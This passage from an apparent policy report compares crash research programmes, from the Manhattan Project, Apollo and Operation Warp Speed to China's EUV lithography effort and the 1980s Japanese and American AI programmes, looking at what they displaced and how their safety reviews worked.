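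Apollo saved time through an early decision and fewer test flights, while the Manhattan Project had relied on duplication. Both programmes went ahead before they had proof, and both had priority for materials. President Kennedy gave Apollo the top priority rating, DX, in April 1962. All-up testing worked because NASA had tested the parts thoroughly on the ground, but it did not protect against dangers that nobody was testing for, such as the cabin fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967.

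### Operation Warp Speed made vaccines before they had approval

Warp Speed returned to parallel approaches, backing six vaccines of three types, two of each type. Moderna and Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA, a set of genetic instructions from which the body makes a harmless piece of the virus. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca put similar instructions inside a modified virus. Novavax and a partnership between Sanofi and GSK made the viral protein in a factory. The programme therefore had a second vaccine of the same type if one ran into trouble, and two other types if a whole type failed.

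The two messenger RNA vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020, the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. American regulators didn't authorise the other two candidates. Without the messenger RNA vaccines, Americans would have waited about 11 weeks longer for their first vaccine, during the worst winter of the pandemic. Before 2020 no regulator had approved a messenger RNA vaccine for any disease, so a cautious official with money for only one type might well have chosen another.

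The routes weren't fully independent, though, because all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. If immunity to the spike had given no protection, all six would have failed. Researchers had good reason to target the spike because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses.

Overlapping manufacturing with testing saved more time than anything else the government did. A company normally waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production. Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running, and accepted that it might have to throw the doses away. This did not require shortening the large final trials. The programme also used priority ratings to get scarce equipment and ingredients to the manufacturers.

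Production was still the weak point. By the end of January 2021 the government had delivered only about 50 million of the 300 million doses it had aimed for. Early funding let factories start sooner, but they couldn't reach full output on schedule because nobody had used their processes on this scale.

### China's attempt to build a lithography machine

China is now running a programme that some of its participants compare to the Manhattan Project. It aims to build a machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the circuits of advanced chips, including those that train AI. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never sold one to China.

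Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret government project that Huawei helps coordinate, with thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. By early 2025, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype machine that fills nearly a whole factory floor. The machine produces EUV light but had made no working chips when the report was published. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

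China's project has most of what Groves had: high priority, money, a central authority and more than one approach. Asia Times reports that two teams of scientists are developing light sources in parallel. Unlike Groves's engineers, who were inventing something new, China's are copying a machine that already works. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. A former ASML engineer told Reuters that China can do it and that the only question is how long it will take, because its engineers "aren't starting from zero". They also have parts from old ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components while a camera films each of them.

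Copying has so far been slow where the knowledge is hard to write down. China's prototype lithography machine needs extremely precise mirrors, and China has struggled to match those made by Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. Secrecy probably slows the work too. Huawei keeps its teams apart, and few of their members know what the other teams are doing. An engineer is therefore less likely to notice that one team's failed idea would solve another team's problem, as Oppenheimer noticed with thermal diffusion.

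News from 2026 gives reason to doubt the official dates. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source with an output of 15 watts. Commercial machines need about 500, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The real gap may be wider, because the company seems to measure the light where it is produced, while ASML measures what is left further along. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives this caveat and compares the result to the sources Western companies had between 2007 and 2012. Langdao Silex's device isn't the Shenzhen prototype, so it doesn't show how far the secret project has progressed. But according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, experts doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years.

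China has gone further with an older technology, deep ultraviolet lithography, which prints less advanced chips. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has begun producing these machines in quantity for Chinese chipmakers. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography output at only five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

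A lithography machine also has to meet a harder standard than a bomb, which only has to work once, whatever it cost to make. The machine has to print accurately all day for years, at a price that makes the chips worth selling. A state can insist on the first working chip, but reliability comes from long use, and ASML's machines have had many years of use by paying customers.

### How much of the speed came from direction

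These programmes had several advantages at once, so nobody can divide their speed neatly among the causes. The table sets out what each had.

| Programme | Known at the start | Main alternatives | Work done early | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Fission, and in theory the chain reaction | Two materials, several enrichment methods, two main bomb designs | Factories before the research was finished | A nuclear explosion |
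| Apollo | The physics of spaceflight, and large rocket engines in development | One landing method after 1962 | A contract for the lander before anyone had docked in space | A landing and safe return |
| Warp Speed | The spike protein, and years of work on vaccine types | Six vaccines of three types | Doses before trial results | Fewer cases among vaccinated volunteers |
| Chinese EUV project | That ASML's machine works, and roughly how | At least two light-source teams | Not public | Working chips, then affordable mass production |

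Each programme seems to have needed earlier science. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and gave it to the first volunteer in March, two months before Warp Speed existed. Nobody had to discover how to make a coronavirus vaccine after the programme began. By contrast, researchers still had no HIV vaccine after more than thirty years of well-funded work, because they didn't know how to create lasting immunity to the virus. The Manhattan Project started with the least knowledge of the three American programmes, but its scientists already knew about fission and could see several possible ways to build a bomb.

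The best evidence that direction by one person speeds up a programme is the delay before Groves took over. President Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, almost three years earlier. Some of this delay was unavoidable, since nobody had identified plutonium until 1941. But the science was still unclear when Groves took over in September 1942, as the scientists' answer to him a few weeks later showed. The difference was that one person could now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on factories that might prove useless. Committees and companies rarely do this, because whoever approves the spending gets the blame if it fails.

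Pfizer's vaccine suggests that a government can sometimes get the same result with less control. Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed and ran its own trials. The US government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer received authorisation a week before Moderna, which had worked closely with government scientists and relied heavily on public money. The comparison is imperfect because Pfizer could afford the risk and its partner BioNTech had support from the German government. Moderna had never brought a product to market and probably couldn't have moved so quickly alone. Public money seems to have mattered most for companies that couldn't fund the risk themselves.

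Money alone clearly isn't enough to make a programme fast. Federal energy research after 1973 cost more than Apollo but had no clear test of success, whereas everyone would know whether the atomic bomb had exploded or the astronauts had come home. A clear test makes central direction much more useful, because the person in charge can tell which approach is failing and move its staff to a better one.

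Without such a test, a directed programme can spend years producing impressive results that bring it no closer to the goal. Jo quotes a Korean materials scientist, Kim Hyung-joon, who points out that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that announcing a prototype can attract funds even when commercial use is far away. A Chinese official who hears that a machine produces EUV light still does not know whether it will print a working chip by 2028.

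## What past programmes displaced, and what happened when the bet was wrong

A country that concentrates on one technical goal risks displacing other work and locking itself into an early design. It can also lose the new capability soon after the programme reaches its goal. Nobody can observe research that never happened, so much of the evidence on these losses is indirect.

### President Kennedy and James Webb on the Moon landing

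On 21 November 1962 President Kennedy secretly taped a meeting about whether to ask Congress for roughly $440 million more for Apollo. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, had already tried to get the money from other NASA programmes, including space science. James Webb, the agency's head, refused, and Holmes complained to the press and Congress, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*.

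In Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, President Kennedy asks whether the Moon landing is NASA's top priority, and Webb answers that it is one of the top priorities. Kennedy disagrees, saying that weather satellites, communications satellites and other projects are desirable but can wait six or nine months. He says everything NASA does "ought to really be tied into getting onto the Moon ahead of the Russians". Otherwise the government shouldn't be spending this kind of money, "because I'm not that interested in space". Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* interprets this last remark as mainly about the results of space science. Kennedy also complained that Apollo was wrecking the budget and starving domestic programmes, and contrasted the $7 billion for space with $7 million for research on turning seawater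 into fresh water.

Webb wanted "preeminence in space", meaning broad strength in rockets, satellites and science. His best argument was that NASA couldn't cleanly separate the work Apollo needed from the work it didn't. Nobody knew how the body would cope with long periods of weightlessness, or what the surface of the Moon was like. The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said that engineers were making wild guesses about the surface and that a landing could end in disaster. He proposed giving top priority to any science the landing depended on and letting the president decide the priority of the rest, and President Kennedy agreed.

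But it wasn't always obvious what the landing depended on. Centaur was a small upper-stage rocket for launching robotic probes, and it wasn't part of Apollo. Wernher von Braun, whose centre was developing it, had told Congress it wasn't worth continuing. Centaur burned liquid hydrogen, a difficult fuel that NASA had never used and that both upper stages of the Saturn V would also burn. Webb moved Centaur to another centre and kept it going, and its engineers' experience helped with the Saturn V.

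Webb put his case in a letter nine days later. President Kennedy added no money, but by the following summer he was publicly using Webb's word, "preeminence". According to NASA, nobody discussed paying for an earlier landing again. Webb kept his science budget, though the lunar programme was already taking three-quarters of NASA's money. The extra $440 million probably wouldn't have brought the landing forward much. The lunar module wasn't ready to land until the summer of 1969, which NASA attributes to technical problems that more staff couldn't have solved.

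### Where the extra scientists come from

Research budgets can grow faster than the supply of scientists, who take years to train. Most research spending goes on salaries, so if the number of scientists barely changes, part of any increase will only raise their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. Higher spending raised pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a programme credited with 100 units of extra research would have produced between 67 and 77.

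The higher pay also affects companies that receive no public money. Suppose a country has 100,000 scientists, each paid $100,000, and the government and private companies each spend $5 billion on them. The government then adds $1 billion. If nobody new can enter the profession, average pay rises to $110,000. The government's $6 billion now employs about 54,500 scientists, and the companies' $5 billion employs about 45,500. The government has raised its spending by 20 per cent and gained 9 per cent more scientists, but they all came from private research, so the country is doing no more research than before.

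Real labour markets are less rigid than this, and higher pay eventually attracts more students, but not in time for a programme with a deadline a few years away. Goolsbee's evidence shows that public and private employers compete for scientists, but we can't tell from wages what the private employers would otherwise have invented.

War can also interrupt the training of new scientists. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, reported in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that about 150,000 students had missed out on science and technology degrees because of the war. He expected a shortage of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees by 1955. The military draft, rather than the Manhattan Project, caused most of this loss, but the country was using up its supply of trained people faster than it replaced them.

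The Soviet Union went furthest in diverting resources from the rest of its economy. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a system that gave defence industries the best machinery, staff and pay, and whose leaders could ignore falling living standards and the decline of other industries. Shamberg, an economist who had worked in that system, counts this as one of the reasons the bomb project succeeded.

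### Copying the American bomb

Pyotr Kapitsa was one of two scientists on the nine-member committee that ran the Soviet bomb project. In November 1945 he wrote to Stalin that the project was merely following the American path, and that the country should look for a quicker and cheaper one. He objected to copying, and to the management of Lavrenti Beria, the former secret police chief in charge of the project. Holloway, reviewing Kapitsa's published letters in The New York Review of Books in 1990, found no support for the later legend that he had refused on moral grounds to build the bomb.

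Kozhevnikov (1991) quotes Kapitsa telling Stalin that victory required "a concentration of all efforts in one chosen direction", under a single commander. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head, was instead developing two kinds of reactor and every available method of separating uranium at the same time, which Kapitsa apparently thought was a waste. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitsa wanted to run the project himself. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee in December. A month later Stalin ruled out looking for cheap methods, according to Kurchatov's notes (1946) of his conversation with Stalin.

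The Soviet project copied the American plutonium bomb, using a description from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Soviet designers began experiments on a better design of their own in the spring of 1948, but slowed that work to finish the copy. They tested the copy in August 1949 and their own design in September 1951. Shamberg reports that the Soviet design weighed nearly half as much and was twice as powerful. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997) gives yields of 22 and 38 kilotons, which would make it about 1.7 times as powerful.

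By most Russian estimates, copying saved about a year. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, still thought decades later that any other choice would have been irresponsible. He and his colleagues also had personal reasons to prefer a design that had already worked. Project veterans told a story that Beria kept a list of who would receive which medal if the test succeeded, and that those at the top would be shot if it failed. Whether or not the list existed, people who expect severe punishment for failure tend to choose a proven design, even if another is probably better.

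The Soviet Union lost little by copying the American bomb first, because a team kept working on an alternative design and the government still wanted better bombs after 1949. The rush did more harm to production. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, it left a hazardous and very inefficient production system that took great effort to fix before the second test.

### How submarines shaped the nuclear power station

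An early choice about nuclear reactors has lasted much longer. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. In the 1950s, engineers were also building reactors that used gas, heavy water or liquid sodium, and gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's programme to build a reactor for submarines, favoured a light-water design. The main alternative, a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine USS Seawolf, proved unreliable. The first full-scale civilian nuclear power station in the United States, which opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, used a light-water reactor adapted from naval work. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water came to dominate largely because of this head start, although engineers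 considered it inferior to other designs.

Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the first reactor of design A costs 100, the first of design B costs 90, and the cost of either falls by 10 per cent each time the number built doubles. The Navy builds sixteen of A, which brings its cost down to about 66. A power company choosing between A at 66 and B at 90 then buys A, which makes A cheaper still. B would have cost about 59 after sixteen reactors. But it would not match A's price of 66 until the eighth, and no single company has a reason to pay extra for the first seven.

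Another cause, besides costs, is regulation. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that regulators developed their rules alongside light-water reactors, so a company with a different design also has to get it through a licensing system built around light-water designs. Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance* (2025) recounts that even the new designs of the early 2000s mostly evolved from existing light-water types.

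Whether the world lost much is less certain. Engineers know the faults of light-water reactors from decades of operation, but know the alternatives mostly from plans and a few plants. Rickover complained about this comparison in a 1953 memo, observing that reactors on paper are always simple, small, cheap and quick to build, while real ones are late, expensive and complicated. Britain persisted with gas cooling, and its experience was discouraging. Work on the Dungeness B power station began in the mid-1960s, but the station produced no electricity until 1983.

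Cowan makes a stronger case for how the choice came about than for what was lost by it. The Navy picked a reasonable engine for a submarine, where compactness and reliability matter more than fuel costs or waste. Power companies had different needs but ended up with much the same machine.

### What was left of Apollo

The United States lost the ability to send people to the Moon soon after the race ended. NASA stopped production of the Saturn V in 1968, before the first landing, and cancelled three planned landings in 1970. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit again for more than fifty years. The last Saturn V launched the Skylab space station in 1973. After the final Apollo spacecraft flew in 1975, no American went into space until 1981.

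About 400,000 people worked on the space programme at its peak in the mid-1960s, most of them for contractors, and they took a lot of knowledge with them when they left. Around 2012, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took apart a surplus F-1, the Saturn V's main engine, to find out how it worked. The drawings had survived, but they didn't record all the small adjustments workers had made while building each engine largely by hand.

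Some of what NASA built in those years is still in use. The launch pad for the first Moon landing later served the Space Shuttle and SpaceX. Centaur was one of the programmes outside Apollo that Webb had to defend, but modern versions of it are still flying more than fifty years after the last Saturn V.

A programme can create a capability quickly, but somebody has to keep paying for it once the emergency is over. The Manhattan Project's capability lasted much better than Apollo's. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge are still national laboratories because the government went on wanting nuclear weapons and later gave the laboratories other work. No comparable customer wanted regular flights to the Moon. Warp Speed's legacy has been more mixed. Companies can still make messenger RNA vaccines, but in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop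 new ones.

### Evidence of lasting gains

The best evidence that a crash effort can leave a country stronger comes from the Second World War. In *America, Jump-Started*, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush ran and which spent about $536 million on more than 2,200 research contracts. They collected data on the inventions it funded, sorted American patents by county and field of technology, and compared places and fields that had received a lot of OSRD money with those that had received little.

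Before the Second World War, places that went on to do more research for the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had been on similar paths to places that did less. After the war they produced more patents, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s. They also gained more high-technology companies and jobs. American invention as a whole shifted towards the fields OSRD had paid for, such as electronics and communications.

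Supporters of a national AI programme could fairly cite this study as proof that emergency research can have benefits long after the emergency, but it is better evidence for a broad programme under pressure than for concentrating on one device. OSRD wasn't a single-goal programme like the Manhattan Project. It worked on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs, rockets, a fuse that made a shell explode near its target, and many other things. It also handled the early research on the atomic bomb, but the Army took that over and spent nearly four times OSRD's whole contract budget on it.

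Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the space race in *Moonshot* (2023). NASA may have chosen places that were going to grow anyway, so comparing places that received its money with places that didn't isn't enough. Kantor and Whalley used declassified American intelligence reports on Soviet space technology to work out which technologies the rivalry would make valuable. They then found the places that had been patenting in similar fields before the race began. These places gained from space spending because of what the Soviet Union was doing, not because NASA expected their economies to boom.

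NASA's contracts raised manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. People moved to the places that received the money, but this didn't account for the gains, and the industries also grew nationally. However, the effect was about as large as economists find for other kinds of government spending, so spending the money on something else could have produced similar jobs and factories. Apollo seems to have been neither a drain on the economy nor a special source of growth, at least in manufacturing.

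Other research is more favourable to public research in general. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* describes how Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied changes in federal research budgets that were unrelated to the state of the economy, including the expansion of space research during the rivalry with the Soviet Union. They found that civilian research led to large productivity gains after several years, but found no clear gain from defence research. Their civilian category combines NASA with medical, energy and basic science, so we can't tell whether the gains came from the Moon landing or from the broader research that Webb was defending.

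These results are compatible with Goolsbee's. A sudden increase in spending can bid up wages and draw scientists from other employers for a few years, while also creating laboratories, companies and skills that bring benefits over the next thirty. How a government should weigh these effects depends partly on how long it expects the race to last.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Governments have run two large programmes that aimed to build intelligent machines within about ten years. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the first in 1982. It expected its Fifth Generation computers to reason, hold conversations and translate languages. A new institute in Tokyo, led by Kazuhiro Fuchi, brought together researchers from the country's main electronics companies. The project had a clear goal, a central organisation and a deadline, but no legal priority over other work.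 It cost about 54 billion yen (about $400 million) over ten years.

Fuchi bet on logic programming, in which the programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given that Hana is Ken's mother, Ken is Yui's father and a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can infer that Hana is Yui's grandmother. Fuchi's team thought that intelligence consisted largely of steps like this, and that special computers with hundreds of processors could perform enough of them at once. The target was between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

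The engineers largely built the machines they had promised. By 1992 companies had made five different prototypes, the largest with 512 processors, and the best reached the lower part of the target range. But hardly anyone wanted them, because ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that special hardware for logic made little commercial sense. Reasoning from rules also turned out to be a small part of what people do when they understand a sentence or recognise a face, and nobody could write down enough rules to cover the rest. The project had quietly dropped most of its goals for conversation and translation.

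The programme had a clear test of success, inferences per second, but it measured the wrong thing. The number rose each year without the machines getting much closer to understanding Japanese. Building five prototypes gave little protection against a wrong bet, because although their processors and connections differed, they all ran the same kind of logic program and so depended on the same assumption about intelligence.

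A different approach was available in Japan at the time. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the broadcaster NHK, had published a neural network that learned to recognise handwritten characters. It was a forerunner of the networks that transformed computer vision in the 2010s. A ten-year project built on neural networks would probably have missed its goals too, because they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1982. But the ministry could have kept a small group working on them, much as the Soviet bomb designers did with their lighter design.

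The project left behind some respected work on parallel programming, a generation of trained researchers, and software that the ministry gave away in 1992. One of its programs settled several open questions in algebra. Japan's computer companies lost little, since they had never stopped developing conventional machines. The ministry had hoped they would invest large sums of their own money, and their refusal now looks like good judgement.

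### Strategic Computing

The second programme was partly a reaction to the first. American computer scientists warned that Japan was about to take the lead, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used this fear to win support for its Strategic Computing programme. The programme spent about $1 billion over ten years. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002).

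DARPA planned three demonstrations: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic co-pilot for the Air Force and a system to help the Navy manage battles. These would require better machine vision, speech recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists). The software would need faster chips and parallel computers. DARPA expected all this work to advance together on a timetable, so that each part would be ready when another needed it.

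The parts didn't advance together, and the vehicle was the most visible example. In 1985 it followed an empty road for about a kilometre at roughly walking pace, which met the first target. Later targets were much harder because shadows and changes in the road surface confused its vision software. The contractor had to give demonstrations on fixed dates, so it used the equipment available rather than wait for the advanced computers that other contractors were still developing. Expert systems worked in narrow subjects but failed in situations their rules didn't cover. In the late 1980s DARPA ended the vehicle demonstrations, and a new head of its computing office cut the AI work sharply and moved the emphasis to fast computers.

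Roland and Shiman put much of the blame on the failure to connect the programme's parts. Better management might have helped, but no manager could have scheduled the discoveries that machine vision needed. The Manhattan Project had also built things before the research was finished, and it nearly failed in 1944. But its scientists had a sound theory of fission, while DARPA's had no comparable theory of intelligence.

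Strategic Computing left more behind than the Fifth Generation project did. It helped establish parallel computing in the United States and supported steady progress in speech recognition. Research it funded also contributed to a planning program that the military used to move forces during the Gulf War. Its most interesting by-product was a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained it with some of the programme's money. The network learned from examples and needed no rules about roads. Developers now train AI in a similar way, but in 1989 this was a minor project in a programme devoted mostly to other methods.

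The two countries had given each other a reason to hurry, but both relied heavily on the same approach, in which people wrote down knowledge as rules. Competition between states doesn't guarantee that they will try different approaches if each fears falling behind in whatever the other is doing.

### Judging from the successes alone

In January 1971 President Nixon asked for the same kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. He had concluded from those two successes that the method would work on cancer, which was a different kind of problem. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. Researchers have learned a great deal about cancer since then, and US death rates have fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, but there was no single discovery that a deadline could have sped up.

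People make this mistake easily because they remember successful programmes and forget the others. Suppose governments run ten single-goal programmes and four of them succeed. If the public remembers all four successes and only one of the failures, the method seems to work 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40. These are some of the programmes that people leave out:

| Programme | Dates | Goal | Result |
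|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–61 | A bomber that could stay in the air for days | About $1 billion spent; no aircraft flew on nuclear power |
| Soviet Moon landing | 1964–74 | Land a cosmonaut before Apollo | All four launches of the N1 rocket failed |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–92 | Computers that reason and converse | Working machines that few people wanted |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–93 | Three intelligent military systems | Useful by-products, but no general machine intelligence |

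This isn't a fair sample either, since it includes only failures. A fair test would start with every programme that had one goal, high priority and a deadline, and follow them all. It would also include programmes that spread their money widely, because many of those fail too. Federal energy research after 1973, for example, had several goals and fell short on most of them.

Looking only at successes also makes it hard to tell what caused them. Even if every famous programme had a powerful director and a deadline, these may not explain its success. Fuchi was also a forceful leader with a deadline, and DARPA set its contractors a series of deadlines. The two AI programmes, however, lacked a well-understood scientific basis for the result they had promised.

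The Soviet Moon programme makes a better comparison with Apollo because the goal and the physics were the same. The Soviet government approved a landing only in 1964, three years after President Kennedy's speech, and spent less than the United States did. Its two leading rocket designers, Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko, quarrelled over which fuel to use and ended up working on separate projects. To save time and money, the engineers never built a stand for ground-testing the N1 rocket's whole first stage, with its thirty engines. NASA did test its first stage that way. The comparison supports the case for central authority, since the Soviet programme suffered without it, but also the case for money and patient testing.

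A failed programme may still have been a reasonable bet. If a success would be worth $100 billion, a government can sensibly spend $10 billion on a project with a 30 per cent chance of working, even though it will probably lose the money. It can limit the loss by stopping when evidence suggests the project will fail, but this is politically difficult after years of promises. In March 1961, two months before he asked Congress to support a Moon landing, President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme after fifteen years of work because a useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

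## What happened to safety review in past programmes

The Manhattan Project, the Soviet bomb project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed all employed people to look for dangers. Most of these people worked for the organisation they were checking, and few could stop its work. The clearest exception was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which made vaccine companies wait for safety data in autumn 2020.

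### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, physicists under Robert Oppenheimer were studying whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger explosion through fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. Edward Teller noticed that the heat might also make nitrogen in the air fuse. If this released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread across the planet. Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who ran the research. Compton wrote in his memoirs that they agreed never to make the bomb unless the calculations firmly ruled this out.

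The fullest written version of the calculation is a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since made public. They compared how fast nitrogen in very hot air would produce energy with how fast the air would lose it as radiation. The reaction can keep going only if the gains exceed the losses at some temperature. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for example that fast nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. The losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. The first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, whereas by the report's figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material.

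The physicists were convinced that the bomb would not destroy the world. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, which defends their safety check, quotes an interview in which Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, agreed that he had been completely certain of this by the time of the test. Enrico Fermi took bets beforehand on whether the bomb would destroy the world, but according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) he was joking.

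Compton reportedly later told an interviewer that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a number. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. Still, Compton apparently thought a risk of that size was just about acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to 6,900 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent estimates that matching existing policy on radiation hazards would require a yearly risk of global catastrophe below about one in a million billion. He wants society to agree on limits before any such experiment, advised by experts with no stake in it.

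Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, objects that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and that the physicists had reason to want a reassuring answer. He also points to a serious mistake Los Alamos made in a similar calculation. In 1954 its scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing.

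The comparison is a little unfair because the Castle Bravo figure was a best estimate. The ignition calculation deliberately exaggerated the danger, so an ordinary numerical error would have mattered less. But the mistake in 1954 was to leave out a reaction, and exaggerating the known reactions does not protect against that. Konopinski and his colleagues admitted that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called for more work a year after the Trinity test. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, while a "red team" looked for the strongest reasons not to proceed. Either would have taken only a few physicists away from other work.

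### Fallout from the Trinity test

Igniting the atmosphere would have killed the scientists along with everyone else, whereas fallout, the radioactive dust from an explosion, mainly endangered ranchers who did not know a test was coming.

To study fallout, Los Alamos detonated 108 tons of conventional explosive in May 1945, with a little dissolved plutonium threaded through the pile to show where the radioactivity would go. Weeks later, two of its scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that dust might force the evacuation of nearby towns. Hirschfelder recalled that very few people believed them (National Security Archive, 2024).

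James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, took the safety plan to General Groves, who asked whether Nolan was a "Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper publisher. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract the press. Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief medical officer, eventually persuaded him to approve the plan, but it gave the doctors little power. Hempelmann's *Health and Monitoring Organization and Preparations* (1976) makes the doctors advisers and leaves decisions about hazardous work to the test director. It also requires them to keep records that might matter in a legal case.

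The official limit on exposure was 0.1 roentgens a day. Oppenheimer approved evacuating residents only if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens, at least 600 times the daily limit. An exposure of 100 roentgens over a short period can cause radiation sickness. The Army stationed 144 men nearby with food and shelter for 450 people, and prepared a cover story that an ammunition dump containing gas shells had exploded.

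Rain was also a danger, because it would wash the dust down onto people living nearby. The project's meteorologist preferred a later date, but Groves wanted a result for President Truman, who was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. Thunderstorms delayed the test by only an hour and a half, to 5.30 a.m. on 16 July.

The Army dismissed its evacuation force that afternoon without moving anyone. Monitors then found that the planners had missed several families. The Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson near a heavily contaminated canyon, received an estimated 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the allowable limit was 1.4. Doctors visited them several times and thought they looked healthy, but apparently never mentioned the risk. Nobody monitored Ruidoso, where there was a girls' summer camp. Warren wrote privately that it had been a "narrow escape", because a steady wind would have killed people.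 Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's medical director, said years later that a few people had probably been overexposed but nobody could prove it, so "we just assumed we got away with it".

Warren recommended that nobody live within 150 miles of any future test. In 1951 the government began testing in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas.

Fallout from the Trinity test travelled much further than the monitors could follow it. Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, combined historical weather data with a model of how particles move and found that the fallout reached 46 states within ten days. The health effects are less certain. The National Security Archive cites National Cancer Institute estimates that fallout could account for 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers and 0.3 per cent of all cancers among people living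 in New Mexico in 1945. Congress left these residents out of the compensation scheme it created in 1990. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reports that a law passed in July 2025 included them and offers $100,000 to each person who qualifies.

### Hanford's spare tubes and its chimneys

At Hanford, DuPont's caution about the reactor saved the Manhattan Project a long delay. The uranium fuel sat in aluminium tubes that ran through a block of graphite, and river water flowed past the fuel to cool it. Physicists in Chicago calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500 tubes. DuPont's engineers knew from experience that new chemical plants seldom work exactly as designed, so they made room for 2,004, a third more. Some physicists complained that this wasted time and money.

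The first reactor started up in late September 1944. After a few hours its power began to fall, and it went on falling until the reaction stopped. The next day the reactor came back to life, and then faded again. John Wheeler, a physicist who had worried about something like this, and Fermi worked out the cause:

1. Fission produces iodine-135, half of which turns into xenon-135 in about seven hours.
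2. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well, so as it builds up it stops the chain reaction.
3. Half of the xenon then decays in about nine hours, and the reaction can start again.

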